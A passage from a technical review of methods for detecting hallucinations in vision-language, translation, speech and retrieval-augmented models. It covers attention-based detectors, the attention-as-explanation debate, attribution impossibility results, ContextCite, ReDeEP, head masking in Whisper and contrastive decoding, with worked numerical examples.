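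Even in the later range, the amount of attention can carry information when the averages are equal. Suppose one head gives the image 60% of its attention for real objects and 20% for hallucinated ones, and another head does the opposite. The average is 40% in both cases, but a classifier that uses each head's value separately can distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones. Jiang and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.87 in these layers. Wang and colleagues therefore show at most that the average amount is similar there, and they present this in a chart without a statistical test. Their stronger conclusion, that insufficient attention does not cause object hallucination, goes beyond this evidence.

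Position could also explain part of the difference Jiang and colleagues found between real and hallucinated objects, since objects named later would tend to have a lower SVAR whether or not they are real. Jiang and colleagues asked for a detailed description, while Wang and colleagues only asked the model to describe the image. The simpler request may have produced shorter texts with less variation in position. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same point in a description would show how much of the difference remains.

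### Models, questions and labels

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, compared several detectors on three models, using both descriptions and POPE questions. Their own detector, CADMP, measures how far the distribution of attention over the image moves from one layer to the next:

$$K_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} q_{i,j}\,\bigl(\log q_{i,j} - \log q_{i-1,j}\bigr)$$

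In this formula, $q_{i,j}$ is image token $j$'s share of the image attention in layer $i$. If the attention moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) over two tokens, $K_i$ is 0.51, and if it doesn't move, $K_i$ is 0. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects had more of this movement, mainly between layers 8 and 16. A small classifier combines the values from all layers with the effect of hiding part of the image. The table gives ROC AUCs:

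| Detector | Descriptions: LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Descriptions: InternVL-2.5-4B | POPE: LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE: InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.726 | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.811 | 0.808 | 0.832 |
| SVAR | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.825 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.625 |
| CADMP | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

SVAR works on descriptions from all three models, so the difference in attention is not specific to LLaVA. But on yes-or-no questions, SVAR is clearly worse than entropy, which needs only the output probabilities, and even CADMP has little or no advantage over entropy. The task seems to matter more than the model, possibly because a wrong "yes" has different causes from an invented object in a long description.

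Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) argue in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* that in the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the system message takes attention that the image and the user's question both need. On HallusionBench, a set of misleading visual questions, the model normally answered 45.6% correctly. Moving the system message's attention to the image raised this to 51.5%, and moving it to the question raised it to 58.0%. A shortage of image attention alone would not explain why moving attention to the question helped more.

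Some of the improvement comes from answering "no" more often, since always answering "no" would have scored 57.8%. But the share of matched question pairs with both answers correct also rose, from 9.8% to 23.3%, which that strategy could not have achieved. On another benchmark, MME, moving the attention to the question lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 61.3%, so more attention to the image or the question is not always better.

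Labels and implementations also affect the results. Nguyen and colleagues found that CHAIR's software missed some words and returned too many others, so they had GPT-4o label the objects using the image, its human captions and its object list. This covers more words, but GPT-4o can make mistakes about images. Jiang and colleagues use "SVAR" for a simple sum, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a neural network under that name for their comparison. The published AUCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO descriptions range from 0.74 to 0.85.

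The results for DHCP, a classifier trained on attention to the image, vary even more. On POPE questions answered by LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUC was 0.61 in Wen and colleagues' tests, 0.69 in Nguyen and colleagues' and 0.95 in Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *VIB-Probe*. The tests may have used different training examples and definitions of an error, but with a range this wide, comparing AUCs from separate papers is almost meaningless. Comparisons within one paper are informative, but they depend on how carefully the researchers set up their competitors' methods.

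### Trained probes and gradients

VIB-Probe is a classifier that uses the outputs of all attention heads rather than their attention weights. A head's output includes the value vectors, so the probe can detect what information the attention brought in as well as where it came from. During training, a penalty limits how much of this information the probe keeps, to discourage it from learning irrelevant details. Even with access to every head, the probe did worse on descriptions. Its average AUC over four models was 0.96 on POPE but 0.75 on COCO descriptions, where DHCP reached 0.73.

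The probe also does not show whether the model used the image. It could learn which objects models tend to hallucinate, or recognise the kind of scene in which they do so. The same applies to the separate model trained on HalLoc, whose only inputs are the image and the text.

Zhang and colleagues use gradients to find the heads that matter most to the probe. If $s$ is the probe's risk score and $o^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the importance of the head is

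$$I^{\ell,h} = \left|\,\nabla_{o^{\ell,h}}\, s \cdot o^{\ell,h}\,\right|$$

This method is gradient times input, applied to attention heads instead of input tokens. It explains the probe's score rather than the model's choice of word, so it doesn't measure how much the source contributed. The AttnLRP work on multimodal models mentioned earlier uses relevance to steer a model while it writes. A researcher could use the same relevance values to measure source contribution, by dividing the credit for each object word among the image, the instructions and the prefix. This would test the claims that models use the image too little and rely too much on earlier text, without treating attention weights as contributions, though it would still miss errors like the lamp that the model called a bowl.

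## Experiments that remove the source or disable parts of the model

A score can detect hallucinations without measuring use of the source. For example, invented objects tend to come late in an image description, so any score that changes as the text grows will correlate with them. Intervention is a stronger test than correlation. If a score marks certain source words as important to a prediction, deleting those words should change the prediction more than deleting low-scoring words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that attention maps can suggest hypotheses, but that establishing a cause requires ablation, the removal of a component.

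Interventions can also mislead. If a document gives a date twice, deleting either mention may leave the output unchanged even though the model used both. A deletion can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Even a perfect intervention shows only that the model used the source, and the output may still misstate what the source says.

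### The dispute over attention as explanation

Several papers from 2019 and 2020 used interventions to test whether attention weights show which words led to a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word in turn, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with word removal. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. A recurrent encoder mixes information between words, so the weight on one position also reflects other words.

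They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. When the task was detecting diabetes from hospital records, however, changing the weights did change the prediction for patients with the diagnosis, probably because a few words are enough to identify it.

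Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from a model's attention by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the others. In models that attend to whole sentences, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing a random one. For 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. They then removed items in order of importance until the class changed, since a good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for over half of the documents. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

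Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's altered weights did not come from any trained model. A network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest, whereas the altered weights were chosen freely for each text. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests:

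- **Equal weights.** On one news dataset, a model forced to attend equally to every word had an F1 score of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. Shuffling the weights proves little if the model hardly needs them. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random seeds.** They trained eight models from different starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the altered weights there less surprising.
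- **Weights in a simpler model.** They transferred the learned weights to a small network that sees each word without its neighbours. Its F1 score for diabetes was 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. This worked, but the differences were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. In the small network, the adversary's weights gave an F1 score of only 0.503 for diabetes.

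The small network shows that learned attention weights contain information about which words matter. But the adversary shows that a model can make the same predictions with considerably different attention, so an attention map is not the only explanation consistent with the model's behaviour. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model or only plausible to a reader.

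Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued that developers who want to know which input words mattered most should use gradients, LRP or deletion instead of attention. These methods measure this directly and usually follow the whole computation, whereas attention describes one point in it. Their paper contains no new experiments, but it cites earlier research that limits how far the dispute over attention applies to hallucination detectors. In that research, random attention weights barely affected text classification, but forcing equal weights on a translation model made it much worse. Jain and Wallace had not tested translation, and Serrano and Smith warned that their own test would not suit it, because almost any change can alter a translation.

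Translation models therefore depend on their attention, but this doesn't guarantee that attention weights can be used to detect hallucinations, and on *HalOmi* they did little better than chance. The weights also don't have to explain the output to be useful, since an unusual attention pattern can indicate a hallucination even if it is only a side effect of the underlying error.

### Impossibility results for feature attribution

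Attribution methods have limits of their own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the best-known ones can do no better than guessing at certain questions about a model. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input $x$ and its average output for a baseline $\mu$:

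$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, the attribution for a feature depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The questions concern how the output responds when a feature changes within some distance of its present value. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously over this range and that the baseline includes values outside it. It also assumes that the model could belong to a rich class of functions, which can behave in any way of interest near the input and follow simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition. Then any test that relies only on the attributions satisfies

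$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case, which a coin toss can match.

An example with one input shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, integrated gradients assigns the input $f(1)-f(0)$. Model A rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Model B stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.9, then climbs steeply, passing 2 at an input of 1. The input gets an attribution of 2 in both models, but changing it slightly from 1 has no effect on model A's output and a large effect on model B's.

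This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that the methods fail on any particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat chance on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

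A hallucination detector instead needs to measure what would happen if the whole source were missing. Completeness is useful for this. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the token that the model chose, and let the baseline keep the target prefix but replace the source. The unchanged prefix then receives no attribution, so the source's attributions add up to the exact effect of replacing it. But we can get the same number by running the model with each version of the source and subtracting the log-probabilities, as contrastive log-probability does with an empty source. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly. This can take a lot of computation when the question is about small changes. In one of their examples, testing whether a model is sensitive to ten features takes about 20,000 evaluations.

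The theorem as it stands doesn't apply to LRP or ALTI+, because neither is complete in the sense above. LRP distributes the logit itself, and ALTI+ produces shares that add up to one. They may still be unreliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves separately that attribution to individual features fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and shows that attribution to groups of features can avoid this. The words of a sentence are strongly correlated, so this is an argument for scoring phrases or the whole source rather than single words.

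### Deleting parts of a document

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, query the model directly, but with few enough queries to be practical. Their method finds which sentences of a document led a language model to write a particular statement:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the document.
2. Compute the probability $p$ that the model now gives to its original statement.
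3. Repeat this, usually 32 times or more, and fit a linear model to the results.

The linear model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it is not. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. Few sentences usually matter to a given statement, so the researchers use a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. In one of their examples, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

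Suppose that $b=-3$ and that three sentences have weights of 4, 1 and 0. With all three present, the sum is 2 and the statement's probability is 0.88. Removing only the first sentence lowers the probability to 0.12, removing only the second lowers it to 0.73, and removing only the third doesn't change it.

Deleting several sentences at once also helps when a document repeats itself. Suppose the left side of the equation is 2 if at least one of two sentences is present and −3 if both are missing. Deleting one sentence at a time gives each a score of zero. A regression over all four combinations gives each a weight of 2.5.

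Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and on two sets of questions about documents, using up to 1,000 examples of each. They deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. The test favours ContextCite because it learns to predict the effect of deletions, but a measure of use should also capture that effect. Attention averaged over all heads came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so an attention score that works on one model may need retesting on another.

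"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds what supports it. The researchers combined the two. They used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced an answer from Llama-3-8B. To test whether those sentences supported the answer, they gave the model only those sentences and asked whether the answer was correct. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than giving the model the whole document.

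Applying this to ordinary translation would mean deleting words, because the source is a single sentence. Deleting random words can make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning, so it is harder to separate the effect of losing a word from the effect of a damaged input.

### Use of a document and use of stored knowledge

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to measure directly what a model draws on when a statement doesn't come from the document. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Even when the document is correct, a model can contradict it or add to it, often because it learned something else in training.

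Their external context score starts from the 10% of document tokens to which a head attends most. The score is the cosine similarity between the average last-layer vector of these tokens, $e$, and the last-layer vector $x_n$ at the current position:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{e\cdot x_n}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x_n\rVert}$$

A head can attend strongly to the right passage and still get a low score if the model's final vector no longer resembles it.

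The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. Sun and colleagues use the logit lens to read a distribution over the vocabulary before and after the network, then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 0.28 if the probabilities of two candidate words change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8. This score covers the part of the model that ALTI+ leaves out, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. A network that moves the prediction back from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.1 also scores 0.28, although it may be restoring the document's answer.

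The researchers computed both scores for Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinated responses. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses. Further analysis suggested that hallucinations came more often from the model losing information after its heads had attended to it than from the heads failing to attend to the document. A detector that uses only attention weights would miss such a loss.

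Those findings are correlations, so Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model. They added noise to the attention of copying heads, which tend to carry information unchanged from one position to another, and separately amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. These components therefore matter for truthful answers, but the experiment doesn't show that too much stored knowledge produces hallucinations, because any serious damage to a model can make its answers less probable.

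In a more relevant test, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks, and they report that this made Llama models more truthful. Their detector combines the two scores in a regression. *SEReDeEP* (2025) extends the detector with semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about an answer's meaning rather than its wording.

### Masking attention heads in Whisper

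Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025) disabled parts of Whisper large-v3 to see which of them produce text when nobody is speaking. They used 8,732 short clips of street music, air conditioners and other city sounds, and counted any text as a hallucination. Whisper hallucinated on 99.97% of the clips and transcribed 55.2% of them as "so". Conformer-CTC, a recogniser with a different design, hallucinated on 13.5%.

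Whisper's decoder has 20 self-attention heads per layer, which attend to the text already written and not to the audio. The researchers masked one head number at a time and then combined the three whose removal helped most. Word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, show the damage to ordinary transcription:

| Heads masked | Clips with hallucinations | Word error rate, clear recordings | Word error rate, harder recordings |
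|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

The researchers conclude that three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. The table supports only the weaker claim that disabling these heads together prevents about that many. The effects of masking different heads aren't additive, since masking a fourth head made the results worse, and masking heads 1 and 11 was worse than masking head 1 alone. The researchers apparently masked each head number in every layer at once, though heads with the same number in different layers need not have anything in common. They also report that masking any of 12 other heads increased hallucinations, but only two or three clips were free of hallucinations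 before masking, so the increase can't have been more than two or three clips.

Whisper may hallucinate because its self-attention heads are involved in a general tendency to output text, rather than because it relies too much on its own prefix. When it outputs "so", its most common output, over the noise of an air conditioner, there are no earlier words for it to rely on. A general tendency to output text would also explain why masking these heads makes real transcripts worse.

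Training the three heads on 105 hours of noise with blank transcripts worked better than masking them. The hallucination rate fell to 15.5%, and word error rates rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training the whole decoder in the same way almost eliminated hallucinations but left the model almost unable to transcribe speech, with a word error rate of 100%.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) raises a doubt about tests of this kind. Of the models it compared, the one that invented the least text over non-speech sounds also deleted 58% of repeated speech and recovered the fewest spoken phrases. A model can thus learn to suppress "thank you" even when someone says it. Tests on audiobooks won't reveal this, since the same model matched the original Whisper on LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings. The study's remedy was to train on silence and on synthetic recordings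 of 40,891 phrases that models hallucinate, in 100 languages. Hallucinations over silence fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, while the share of spoken phrases recovered rose from 69.8% to 82.7%.

Aparin and colleagues intervene earlier, by altering the encoder's vectors before decoding starts. Changing selected features from a sparse autoencoder reduced hallucinations more than adjusting the vectors directly, for both sizes of Whisper and on every set of non-speech recordings. These results show that the encoder's vectors also influence whether Whisper invents text, so interventions can target the encoder as well as the decoder's heads.

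### Distorting the image

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) uses an intervention to choose better words. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) runs the model on the real image $v$ and on a copy $v'$ distorted with random noise. It then combines the two scores for each possible word $y$:

$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v')$$

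A word that remains likely when the image is unreadable probably comes from expectations about language, so the formula lowers its score. Suppose a picture shows a dog with a ball. With the real image, the logits are 2.2 for "frisbee" and 2.0 for "ball". With the distorted image, they are 2.1 for "frisbee" and 0.5 for "ball". If $\alpha$ is 1, the combined scores are 2.3 for "frisbee" and 3.5 for "ball", so the model now correctly chooses "ball".

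Used alone, the formula can also promote absurd words. A word with a logit of −3 given the real image and −10 given the distorted one would get a combined score of 4, higher than both earlier words. VCD therefore has a plausibility constraint, which excludes words much less probable than the most probable word given the real image.

The published results include the hardest set of POPE's yes-or-no questions. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so the last column below can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

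| Model | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary | 75.1% | 79% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 76.1% | 89% | 37% |
| Qwen-VL | Ordinary | 75.5% | 71% | 20% |
| Qwen-VL | VCD | 80.0% | 84% | 24% |
| InstructBLIP | Ordinary | 70.6% | 84% | 43% |
| InstructBLIP | VCD | 75.1% | 86% | 36% |

Accuracy rose for all three models, but only InstructBLIP hallucinated less. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL hallucinated more, answering "yes" more often when asked about absent objects. Their accuracy still rose because they also recognised more of the objects that were present.

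Two later papers, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) and *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), argue that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination. The second paper attributes the improvement in free descriptions entirely to the plausibility constraint, which brings random sampling closer to always choosing the most probable word, and none of it to the comparison with the distorted image.

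Researchers have continued to vary the comparison. The M3ID method leaves out the image, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2024). *Mask What Matters* (2026) hides regions that correspond to objects. DeCoRe, described in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), compares a language model with a copy that masks the heads that retrieve information from the context. If the 2026 criticism is right, each of these methods needs to be tested against a control that keeps the plausibility constraint and drops the comparison.

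The criticism concerns choosing words. Comparing two images could still help detect errors, because a detector only has to rank words by how suspect they are, whereas VCD has to find the right replacement. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, for instance, detected hallucinated objects fairly well using a comparison with other images.

### Four combinations of use and support

The German sentence "Frau Keller flog am Montag in die Vereinigten Staaten von Amerika" means "Ms Keller flew to the United States of America on Monday". A translation model could relate to this sentence in four ways.

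**The model uses the source, and the output is supported.** For example, the model translates "Montag" as "Monday". If the source were hidden, another day would be about as likely.

A model can use the source but misread it. For example, it might render "Ms Keller" as "Ms Cellar" because "Keller" is also the German word for a cellar. The wrong name comes directly from the source. Similarly, a vision-language model might call a ceramic-looking patch of an image a bowl.

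A model's output can be correct even when the model barely uses the source. After "the United States of", speech recognisers often write "America" with little use of the audio, just as almost any English speaker could.

**The model does not use the source, and the output is unsupported.** For example, it writes "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A microwave that a model adds to its description of a kitchen picture may be another example. When Wang and colleagues hid the part of the picture that had received the most attention, such objects stayed in the description and the attention moved elsewhere. They suggest that the model attends to some region out of habit, while the word comes from its expectations.

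With invented probabilities, the four cases might look like this:

| Output word | Probability with the source | Probability without it | Log of the ratio | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Cellar | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 8.7 | No |
| America | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Yes |
| helpful | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.06 | No |

The ratio separates the first two words from the last two, but it can't separate "Monday" from "Cellar" or "America" from "helpful". By this measure, the wrong name depends on the source more than any other word does. Even a perfect version of ALTI+, LRP or ContextCite would have the same problem, because these methods also measure how much the output uses the source, not whether the source supports it. The amount of attention on the source is at best another measure of use.

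Output probability, by contrast, would flag "Cellar" first in this example, because the model gave the name a low probability. But it gives "helpful" a good score, and it would miss the wrong name too if the model had given it a high probability.

Scores for patterns over a whole output, such as staticity and Wass-to-Data, can more easily separate "America" from "helpful". "America" needs little from the source, but the words around it draw on different parts of the German in turn, as they should. The sentence about the staff may have no such pattern. Averaging source contribution over a sentence also helps, because few correct translations consist entirely of predictable words. Neither approach is likely to detect "Cellar", because the rest of that translation is normal.

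Comparing the content of source and output is the only direct way to find a misreading. External detectors do this, though one wrong name may barely change a sentence-similarity model's score. The logit-lens check for invented objects does something similar inside the model. A trained classifier may learn signs of any of the four cases from its examples, and if it does, its success is only weak evidence about whether the model used the source.

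### Catching only the worst errors

Defenders of source-use scores can reply that a screening tool only has to catch translations unrelated to their source, not separate all four cases. A person or a slower external model can then examine the flagged outputs and clear any correct translations that were flagged because their text was predictable.

The evidence from the German-English system supports this for fully detached hallucinations. ALTI+ could find 90% of them in the annotated sample while about two-thirds of its alarms were correct.

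But the reply holds only if the worst errors are the ones most detached from the source. A misread dose can do far more harm than an unrelated compliment to hotel staff. Misreadings may also be more common in some tasks. The experiment with hidden image patches suggests this for invented objects, and a screen for low image use would miss most of them. A hospital that translates discharge instructions would therefore need a separate check on names, doses and dates, whatever threshold it chose for source contribution.
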